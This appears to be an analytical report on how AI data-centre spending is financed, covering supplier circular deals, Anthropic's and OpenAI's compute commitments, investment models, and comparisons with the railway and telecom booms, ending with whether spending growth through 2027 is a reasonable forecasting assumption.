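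Money already raised is safer. Investors who own a 30-year bond can't normally demand early repayment just because they have changed their minds about AI, and buyers of new shares can't demand their money back at all. A loss of confidence would mainly stop new projects, so data centres that already had their funding would continue to open for some time.

The four largest companies need outside money mostly for growth. If they could raise none in 2027 and put all their operating cash into capital expenditure, they could spend $790–900 billion, 8–24% more than in 2026. Their data centres would still expand, but a projection that assumes spending grows 1.7x a year would be wrong in its first year. Companies that rely mainly on borrowing would probably have to spend less than in 2026.

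### Official warnings and the case for calm

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies building it, mostly as debt. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund listed a reassessment of AI's prospects among the main risks to the world economy, because it could reduce investment and share prices.

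In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, estimated that private-credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. They also found that these companies paid about the same interest margins as other private-credit borrowers. Those margins are hard to reconcile with the high share prices of AI companies, which imply unusually large profits from an uncertain technology. The economists suggested that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

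These warnings concern risks to the financial system, and none predicts when AI spending will slow. They also apply less to the largest companies, which still have little debt compared with what they earn. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October, "We can fund this plan."

Alphabet's accounts support this view. Its long-term debt was $21.6 billion in September 2025, according to Zacks. The Chinese outlet 凤凰AI研究院 (2026) reports that it rose about 479% over the following year, which would bring it to about $125 billion. Alphabet's operations generated around $180 billion in cash over the same 12 months, so its long-term debt equals about eight months of operating cash flow, while many healthy companies owe several years' worth.

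Besides its debt, Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of obligations that are mostly leases on facilities it hasn't started using. These payments are spread over many years, and much of the money will buy equipment and energy that Alphabet expects to need. But the commitments leave it less room to cut spending if revenue is lower than expected.

Alphabet borrowed $104 billion in the past year. If it borrows that much every year and its operating cash flow stays level, it will owe two years' worth of operating cash flow by the end of 2028. Lenders might accept that from a company as profitable as Alphabet. But to keep its capital expenditure growing 1.7x a year until 2030, Alphabet would have to borrow much more than $104 billion a year, unless its operating cash flow also grew much faster than the 13% of the first nine months of 2026.

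## What are circular deals, and how firm are the commitments behind them?

Some of the money that AI laboratories spend on computing comes from their suppliers. In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer, which then buys from that supplier. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in OpenAI, which is one of the biggest users of Nvidia's chips.

The laboratories have also signed very large compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion of these contracts, with OpenAI and Anthropic responsible for 89% of the total. It counts each contract at face value, even where the customer could leave early or has only agreed to spend "up to" some amount.

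### How the money goes round

Suppose a chip maker buys $40 of new shares in a laboratory. The laboratory adds $60 from its customers and other investors, and spends the whole $100 on chips that cost the chip maker $30 to make.

| Step | Chip maker's cash | Chip maker's operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the shares | −$40 | $0 |
| Sells the chips | +$100 | +$100 |
| Makes the chips | −$30 | −$30 |
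| Total | +$30 | +$70 |

The chip maker's profit is $40 higher than the cash it gains because the shares count as an asset, not an expense. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker has to write off the shares, which reduces its total profit on the deal to $30. If the laboratory does well, the shares may end up worth far more than $40.

Without the investment, the laboratory could have bought only $60 of chips. The other $40 of chips cost $12 to make, so the chip maker in effect exchanged $12 of manufacturing for shares priced at $40. That is a good trade if nobody else wanted the chips. But if other customers were waiting to buy them, the chip maker gave up $40 in cash, and its sales are no higher than they would have been without the deal. So whether circular deals inflate demand depends a lot on whether chips are scarce.

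Ordinary supplier credit also funds the customer. A manufacturer may let a shop pay 60 days after delivery, but the shop owes a fixed amount on a fixed date, whereas a laboratory never has to repay money that a supplier invested in its shares.

Around 2000, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent young telephone and internet companies money to buy their equipment. When those companies failed, the equipment makers lost both their loans and their customers. Selling shares to a supplier is safer for an AI lab than borrowing from one, because shareholders can't bankrupt the lab by demanding repayment. But some of the AI deals of 2026 use loans and guarantees, which are much closer to what the equipment makers did.

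### OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. The companies had signed a letter of intent, which states their plans but normally doesn't oblige them to carry them out.

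Nvidia's investment in OpenAI shrank from $100 billion to a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). A forecast that counted on the full $100 billion would have been wrong within months. But OpenAI's spending on compute was still on course to triple in 2026, so the smaller investment didn't noticeably hold it back.

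Nvidia also proposed a financial guarantee of as much as $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project in Ohio, then cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion in August 2026 (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). A guarantor pays only if the party it backs doesn't, so the guarantee would cost Nvidia little while OpenAI prospers, but could cost it much more than its $30 billion stake if OpenAI ran out of money.

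In its October 2025 deal with OpenAI, AMD offered its own shares instead of cash. OpenAI committed to buying 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price. According to Tom's Hardware, the warrant covers up to 160 million shares, about 10% of AMD, at $0.01 each. OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all of them. At an illustrative $200 a share, they would be worth $32 billion, so the warrant works like a large discount on the chips.

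AMD has already issued the warrant, but OpenAI can use it only in stages. According to OpenAI, the first part becomes available with the first gigawatt, and the rest as purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones. Deliveries were due to start only in 2026, so most of the warrant still depends on later purchases.

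The share-price condition adds a feedback loop. Large orders from OpenAI may push up AMD's share price, which makes the warrant more valuable and gives OpenAI more money for chips. Conversely, a fall in AI shares would make AMD's chips more expensive for OpenAI at a time when it would probably also struggle to raise money.

OpenAI's biggest known commitments are to cloud companies. AIStockWire's ledger includes about $300 billion for Oracle, as part of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme, and $250 billion for Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI agreed to when it restructured in October 2025. Both were still on the ledger at full value in November 2026.

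OpenAI hasn't published the cancellation terms for most of its contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether they are as strict as Anthropic's or much looser.

The Oracle contract is mainly a purchase, but it can form part of a circle in which Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI paid the $300 billion evenly over five years, it would owe Oracle $60 billion a year, or $15 billion a quarter. OpenAI's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, so Oracle depends on OpenAI's investors as well as OpenAI's customers for payment.

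### Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic

A deal can also grow after it is announced. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure and contracting for up to a gigawatt of additional capacity (Anthropic, 2025). *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic* (Bowden, 2025) reports that, in return, Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic's $30 billion purchase was a commitment, while the amounts for the two investments were upper limits.

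AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that part of the investment arrived in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. By November 2026, Anthropic's minimum payment to Microsoft had risen to $44.9 billion. Even if both suppliers invest the full $15 billion, it will cover only about a third of that payment.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had to describe its contracts in its S-1. Mowshowitz put the compute commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. The total is now $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which cites a November 10 amendment. That figure includes some commitments other than computing.

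Smaller totals in the press cover fewer contracts. For instance, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven contracts worth $630 billion and reports that Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion (70%) of that.

The table's amended figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and its contract terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

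| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave or pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any part of the capacity it hasn't delivered |
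| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for Google's TPU chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Payments vary with price, delivery and how the chips are deployed |

The first three contracts are firm. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion even if it never uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. But the suppliers have to deliver the capacity before they get paid, and Microsoft is already waiting for some of what it rents from others.

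SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that owns the Colossus data centres, has a much looser contract with Anthropic. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. But the contract allowed either company to leave on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Three months of full payments come to $3.75 billion, or about 8% of the reported $45 billion.

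The companies have since expanded the deal, and payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. From early 2027, Anthropic will be able to leave the deal without paying most of the $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI will be able to leave too, and might want the chips back to train its own Grok models. A forecaster can therefore learn from a contract like this who is using the chips now, but very little about who will pay for them in 2029.

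Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate out of its table of obligations. Including it would probably take the total past $1 trillion.

Anthropic has also begun leasing computing equipment for data centres that partners run for it, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic expects long-term savings, but leasing its own equipment exposes it to more of the risk that chips lose value quickly, which a cloud company would otherwise share.

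### The suppliers' money

Three suppliers have agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $77 billion of further financing.

Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, offers the most, at $42 billion. Instead of paying the rent in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic can't use the notes to raise cash for anything else. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with notes, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

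This is vendor financing in the telecom sense, since the supplier provides equipment and accepts debt in place of payment. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, so the arrangement doesn't mean that it is short of money. Anthropic may never use the whole $42 billion.

Google has bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Amazon has bought about $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Some of Google's further funding depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can delay payment if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic has exceeded those targets so far. But if its sales fell, it could lose access to this funding just when it needed the money to pay for computing.

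Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts, along with Amazon's capacity targets and many prices. Investors therefore know that Google can hold back its money, but not how low sales would have to be for it to do so.

### Long contracts with suppliers, short ones with customers

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the 12 months from October 2026. That is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, and it also has staff and other costs to pay. It could cover one such year even if growth stopped, because it has $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. The later years are harder to cover, with another $381 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year, and roughly $449 billion due between 2031 and 2045.

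Anthropic has promised its suppliers about 65 times the $13.8 billion that its customers have committed to pay. Many customers can use less or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign for several years with a fixed minimum. Customers' commitments have risen from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion, but they would have to keep growing at that pace for many years to narrow the gap much.

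Anthropic warns in the filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. It could do so even if growth slows, since doubling its revenue of $68 billion a year would more than cover the average yearly payment through 2030. But that revenue would also have to cover any computing Anthropic hasn't yet contracted for.

In December 2025, Amodei defended buying computing capacity ahead of time, saying that a laboratory has to arrange it years before knowing what it will earn, and loses customers if it buys too little. Anthropic therefore planned around a growth scenario that it expected to beat about nine times out of ten. It beat its forecasts by a wide margin in 2026. But most of the contracts in the table date from 2026, after Amodei described this policy, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic was as careful when it signed them.

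### Do the deals inflate demand?

Critics of circular deals argue that suppliers are partly funding their own sales. If Nvidia gives OpenAI money that comes back as chip orders, Nvidia's revenue overstates what customers would pay without help, and other investors may mistake that revenue for real demand and build more data centres.

The effect of direct investments in shares looks modest. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI and its planned investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic total at most $40 billion. Even if the laboratories had spent all of it on Nvidia's chips within a year, it would have paid for only about 11% of Nvidia's AI chip sales at the July 2026 rate of $375 billion a year. The $77 billion of further supplier financing available to Anthropic is less than 9% of the company's commitments. Most of the money has to come from customers and other investors.

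These percentages exclude Nvidia's investments in other customers. They also exclude guarantees, which may affect demand more than share purchases do. A lender that wouldn't finance a data centre for OpenAI alone might do so if Nvidia promised to cover the losses, and Nvidia would then have created a sale without spending any cash.

Chips have also been scarce in 2026, as the rise in rental prices for old H100s shows. If Nvidia could have sold those chips to other buyers, its deals with the laboratories determined who got them but did little to raise total sales. Circular financing would be much more worrying if rental prices were falling while suppliers kept offering customers more money.

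Defenders see the deals as a sensible way to share risk. A supplier won't build a specialised data centre unless it expects someone to pay for it, and a young laboratory can't easily pay for everything in advance. Supplier investments can solve both problems, and milestones let the supplier stop if the laboratory doesn't use the capacity. A laboratory that commits to too little computing can end up buying more at short notice, which cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic wouldn't have spent that money if its customers weren't using its models.

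So the argument that the deals greatly exaggerate today's demand is fairly weak. The critics' other argument, that the deals make the companies more likely to fail together, is stronger. Google, for instance, is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor, and also buys its models. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, Google could lose a large cloud customer and much of the value of its shares at once. Broadcom could lose its rent and hold notes that Anthropic couldn't repay.

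Sharing risk helps when one supplier runs into trouble, but it doesn't help much if demand for AI falls in general, because that would hurt every company in the circle at once. Some could still survive much larger losses than others. Google earns most of its money from other businesses, while a smaller cloud company that had borrowed to build for a single AI lab might not survive.

Outsiders have trouble tracing these connections. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships, only four of which were named on both sides. The prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion. None of this implies wrongdoing, since companies don't have to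 name every partner and can value the same asset differently. But anyone adding up announced deals will probably count some money twice and miss some.

### How far the contracts reach

Signed contracts are better evidence than announcements because the buyer has to pay to get out of them. But they cover only a small part of the spending that projections assume after 2027.

The table shows what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure if its bill, which was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, doubled every year or grew 4x a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates it has been growing.

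| Period | Already committed | Spending at 2x a year | Spending at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $62 billion | $101 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $1.1 trillion | $12 trillion |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic can make a contract payment in a different quarter from the one in which it records the cost, and because some of the commitments aren't for computing. But the contracts already cover more than a doubling in the first year. In the following years, they cover about a third of what doubling would need and about 3% of what 4x growth would. The $12 trillion figure mainly shows why 4x growth can't last that long.

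Spending may continue without slowing in the later years despite low coverage, because laboratories keep signing new contracts. Anthropic's minimum with Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and the amendment a week later. A forecast that treated the contracts of late 2025 as a ceiling would have been far too low for 2026. But every new contract requires someone to decide that AI will earn enough to pay for it, and the investment assumption is a prediction about those decisions.

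The same applies even more strongly to announced gigawatts. Nvidia's 10 gigawatts for OpenAI may include some of the capacity that Oracle is building for OpenAI, so adding the two announcements could count the same chips twice. Announcements can also share a single cause. A supplier may invest because it expects growth, a laboratory may order more because it has the supplier's money, and a cloud company may build because it has the laboratory's order. A forecaster who treats these three announcements as independent evidence that spending will continue would count the supplier's expectation three times.

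## Is it reasonable to assume that spending will keep growing?

Companies will probably spend more on AI computing in 2027 than in 2026, but most forecasts imply growth of 1.4x to 1.6x, slower than the recent 1.7x. Faster growth is possible because automating work would be enormously valuable and because each company fears falling behind its rivals. But earlier investment booms ended abruptly, even when the technology went on to succeed.

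### What would full automation be worth?

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in March 2025, gives by far the highest figure for what the world should spend on AI. In the model, investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI if it could do all their work. Achieving that a year sooner could justify spending tens of trillions of dollars.

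Several assumptions push the figure up. In the model, a single planner decides all investment in the world economy and tries to make consumers as well off as possible. *GATE* (2025), the paper that describes the model, says that in the standard version the planner also knows in advance how AI will develop. A real company doesn't know this, and it counts only what it can charge, not what its customers gain. The model also assumes that AI can eventually do every task, and that software can replace people in every job without robots. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), gives the huge investment as an example of the unrealistic results these assumptions produce.

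Potlogea and Ho tried making the model more realistic. The result barely changed when they assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research. When they also assumed a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, the optimal level of investment fell to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. The five largest American buyers of AI equipment spent $381 billion in 2025, about one-fortieth of that.

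Potlogea and Ho don't know which missing factor explains the gap. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may see flaws in the model that its developers have missed. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

GATE is a poor guide to what investors will do, because its figure for the first year was far off. It does support Epoch AI's earlier argument that replacing even part of human work could justify trillions in spending. But companies have reason to spend that much only if they can keep enough of the gains, and GATE can't show whether they will, because its planner has no competitors.

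### Working back from spending to expectations

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate what companies must expect from how much they spend. A profit-maximizing company buys equipment until the last purchase earns just enough to cover its depreciation and the return investors require. In the paper's model, if AI becomes twice as productive, it's worth owning twice as much equipment. Wachter and Wachter therefore use the growth in equipment to infer how much more productive managers believe AI has become.

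Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If a quarter of their equipment needs replacing each year, that spending would maintain a stock worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they are expected to spend $2,452 billion, nearly four times that amount.

Suppose they want M times as much equipment as before. They have to replace a quarter of the old stock, add M − 1 times the old stock, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

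**0.25 + (M − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × M = 2,452 ÷ 620**

This gives M = 2.7, so the companies are investing as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive.

The factor of 2.7 depends heavily on 2027, which provides $1,090 billion of the total. No company had issued guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, leases and other disclosures. Without 2027, and with one less year of replacement, the same method gives a factor of about 2.0. A forecaster can't use the 2.7 as independent evidence that spending will grow in 2027, because the calculation already assumes this growth.

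Managers may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method finds the productivity gain that managers believe in, whether or not it has happened. The companies could be in a bubble, or each could be investing to win a market share that they can't all have. To check the second possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company, assuming it expected to be the only survivor. The implied gains ranged from 2.0x for Amazon to 6.1x for Oracle. So even a company that plans to win the whole market must expect a large gain, but at most one can be right about winning.

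Spending could also understate the true gain, because cautious managers may invest too little and a company protecting a monopoly may deliberately hold back.

Even if managers are right, spending doesn't have to keep growing. Once the companies own as much equipment as they want, they only need to replace what wears out or becomes obsolete. Wachter and Wachter calculate what these replacements would cost in 2031, depending on whether AI makes further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030.

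| Further jumps in productivity | Assumed probability | Yearly replacement spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion |

The probabilities come from treating each jump in what AI can do as a coin toss, so they aren't really estimates. With no further jump, spending would end up about 60% below the $1,090 billion expected for 2027, and with one it would end up only 9% above that figure. In this model, companies need repeated jumps to justify years of growing investment.

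### Spending to keep up with rivals

In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn imagines a company that has no competitors and knows that AI will be as important as the internet. He thinks it would build data centres slowly, waiting for some revenue, seeing how its cooling systems performed and improving its designs before building more.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are defending a cloud market that Cahn put at $250 billion, so when one of them builds more, the others feel they have to follow. Land, power and construction workers are scarce, and a company that waits may lose them to a rival. All three are rich enough to survive large losses, so overbuilding is a reasonable defence.

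Suppose two companies can each build slowly for $20 or fast for $40. They split the market equally if they build at the same speed, but if only one builds fast, it gets 80%.

| Value of the market | Both build slowly | One builds fast | Both build fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $30 profit each | Fast builder makes $40, slow builder makes $0 | $10 profit each |
| $60 | $10 profit each | Fast builder makes $8, slow builder loses $8 | $10 loss each |

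When the market is worth $100, each company does better by building fast, whatever the other does. But if both build fast, each ends up with $10, when each could have had $30 if both built slowly. Their spending shows that they fear each other, but it doesn't show that building fast was the best use of the money.

When the market is worth $60, each company does better by building slowly, again whatever the other does. The better choice changes from fast to slow at about $67. Rivalry can therefore sustain spending through a lot of bad news and then suddenly stop sustaining it, so that both companies cut back at once. Real companies have more than two speeds, so the change would be less abrupt, but they watch the same market and each other, so they could still cut back together.

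### How large is the boom?

Wachter and Wachter compare the five companies' capital expenditure with US GDP. It equalled 0.6% of GDP in 2022, 0.8% in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025, and should reach 2.4% in 2026. These percentages somewhat overstate American AI investment, since they include data centres abroad and things like Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by counting only US spending on computers, data-centre construction and networking equipment.

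*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares AI with earlier American investment booms. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, presented the study at a Brookings conference in September, but the averages for the earlier booms come from the March draft.

| Boom | Average investment, share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
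| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (scenario) | 3.6% |

The AI figure assumes that developers complete 183 gigawatts of US data centres by 2032 and start many more, at a total cost of $10.3 trillion by then. The figure has changed with each version of the study. It was 2.8% of GDP in the March draft and is 3.2% in a version published after the conference.

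Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, points out that the number is based on a list of planned and actual projects. A forecast would also have to allow for shortages, higher prices and political opposition. Greenstein considers nearly 3% of GDP unlikely, but half of the 3.2%, or about $560 billion a year, plausible. The five big companies alone plan to spend up to $828 billion worldwide in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. If most of that goes to American data centres, Greenstein's figure leaves little room for growth.

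At its recent growth rate, spending would soon far exceed any of these booms. This table starts from Wachter and Wachter's figure for 2026 and assumes that each year spending grows 1.7x and US GDP grows 3%.

| Year | Spending by the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.76 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4.0% |
| 2028 | $2.2 trillion | 6.5% |
| 2030 | $6.3 trillion | 18% |

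The companies build and sell all over the world, so world output is a fairer comparison for the later years. Their projected spending in 2030 would be about 5% of it, which is still a huge share for five companies. Spending could plausibly keep growing 1.7x a year through 2027 and perhaps 2028, but sustaining that rate until 2030 would probably require AI to speed up the whole economy. The $200 billion cluster that Epoch AI projects for the largest training run of 2030 could still be built even if total spending slowed considerably.

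### How the railway and telecom booms ended

America's railway network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Ahamed (2026) writes in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. Railway companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, so they owed interest whether or not their lines made a profit. Many lines duplicated each other or ran through thinly populated states. By late 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends.

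European investors had bought many of the bonds, but they pulled back after war broke out between France and Prussia in 1870. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a line to the Pacific Northwest. By the start of 1873 he had raised only $14 million, and he began lending the railway his depositors' money. That September, New York's largest banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. Within two years, a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost ceased.

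Railways went on to transform the American economy, and construction boomed again in 1881. But Ahamed estimates that the crash set the network back by about five years. A forecast for 1878 that ignored the crash would have been badly wrong, though a forecast for 1920 could have safely left it out. Most projections of AI computing power look only about as far ahead as the 1878 forecast.

The telecom boom was smaller. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), part of the World Bank's World Development Report, reports that capital spending by publicly traded telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Estimates of the boom's peak spending range from under 1% to about 1.5% of GDP, depending on what they count. The companies expected internet use to keep growing exponentially and borrowed heavily to prepare. When the industry crashed in 2002, telecom companies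 owed about $1 trillion, and only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use. Twenty-three companies went bankrupt.

In both cases, a crisis followed the peak in investment within about three years. Both industries also relied heavily on borrowed money. Taxes paid for most of the interstate highways, and that boom didn't end in a financial crash.

### Is AI different?

Customers are using almost everything AI companies build, which wasn't true of telecoms companies' fibre in 2002. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, writes that companies renting out AI chips reported in November 2026 that customers were lined up for years. This is strong evidence that companies haven't overbuilt yet, but it can't show how they will fare once the data centres now under construction open.

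AI's main buyers are also much richer than the railway companies were, but their wealth protects the boom less than it used to. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital expenditure to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026, for the first time. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that outside investors would provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed from 2025 to 2028. As the companies borrow more, a change of mood among lenders could affect them much as it affected the railways.

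Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that society may gain less from an AI bust than it did from earlier ones. Investors in railways and fibre lost their money but left behind networks that people used for decades. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on computing equipment, which becomes outdated in a few years.

The short life of chips favours continued spending. A glut of fibre lasts a long time, but surplus chips soon become obsolete, so buyers may return sooner. Owners also have to keep buying chips to maintain their capacity. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario with no further jumps, replacement alone costs $441 billion a year, more than the five companies spent on everything in 2025. Owners will spend that much only if their existing chips earn enough to be worth replacing. If managers have badly overestimated demand,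 they could let old chips wear out and spend much less.

### The share falls of autumn 2026

The assumption faced its first serious test of 2026 in late October, when Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its third-quarter results (Subhani, 2026, *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*). The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Xinhua reported another fall on December 4, which left the Nasdaq slightly lower than a month earlier.

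Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that they would keep spending. But they did so in the last week of October, before most of the decline. They normally give their next guidance with their yearly results, in late January or early February, so in early December it is still unclear whether the decline has changed their plans. By mid-November, some analysts had already trimmed their forecasts of AI construction, according to Thoelcke.

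Nvidia's B200 chips cost 28% more to rent in November than in May, so the fall in share prices doesn't seem to reflect a fall in the use of AI. Investors may have decided that the companies will earn less from that use than they had hoped.

*Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 3.2% in July 2026, its worst July in 20 years, and had recovered by mid-August. Amazon and Alphabet still raised their spending plans for 2026 between June and the end of October, Amazon from $200 billion to $220 billion and Alphabet from about $180 billion to $195–205 billion. But a 3.2% fall is small, so this is weak evidence that spending would keep growing after a larger one.

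After the Nasdaq lost about a third of its value in 2022, the five companies' combined spending fell slightly, from $155 billion that year to $150 billion in 2023. Amazon cut its spending from $64 billion to $53 billion, though some of that money had been going to warehouses. These companies have therefore stopped increasing their spending for a year even while they were very profitable. They then increased it by 51% in 2024.

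### How good have past forecasts been?

Most forecasts of AI spending made in 2025 were far too low, including those by TrendForce and Dean, and hyperscalers have already passed Bain's figure for 2030. Companies have also outspent their own plans. In August 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $400 billion on data centres in 2026, according to *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences* (DeLong, 2025). They now expect capital expenditure of more than $720 billion, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). That total includes some spending on other things, but not enough to explain the difference. The asset manager Vanguard found that AI investment had exceeded even its own December 2025 forecast.

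Morgan Stanley did better with its forecast of $2.9 trillion by the end of 2028. The five largest companies will probably have spent about $1.1 trillion of that by the end of 2026. If they spend the same amount in 2027 and again in 2028, they will exceed the forecast by about 15%, even without counting other companies.

These misses are less independent than they look, because they all came from the same surprise, the surge in spending in 2026. Part of that surge paid for more expensive memory chips. Dean, for instance, came much closer on the number of chips than on spending. Projections of computing power should therefore rise by less than the spending forecasts fell short.

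Extending a trend has also produced forecasts that were far too high. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* cites a 2018 OpenAI analysis in which the computing power used to train the largest AI models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 11x a year. Growth since 2020 has been about 5x a year. Extending the faster rate from 2018 to 2026 would have produced a forecast several hundred times too high if growth had actually been 5x a year throughout.

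For 2027, TrendForce's forecast implies growth of about 1.6x for the largest cloud companies. Wachter and Wachter's estimate implies 1.4x for their five companies, and so does Fitzgerald's figure of $1 trillion for the big four. All three are below the 1.7x trend. Spending would stay on trend if TrendForce's forecast turned out to be about 6% too low, or either of the other two about 20% too low. Those errors would be small compared with the errors in forecasts for 2026. If spending didn't grow at all, as in 2023, the forecasts would be too high by a much larger margin.

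## If spending slows, what happens to computing power and to capability forecasts?

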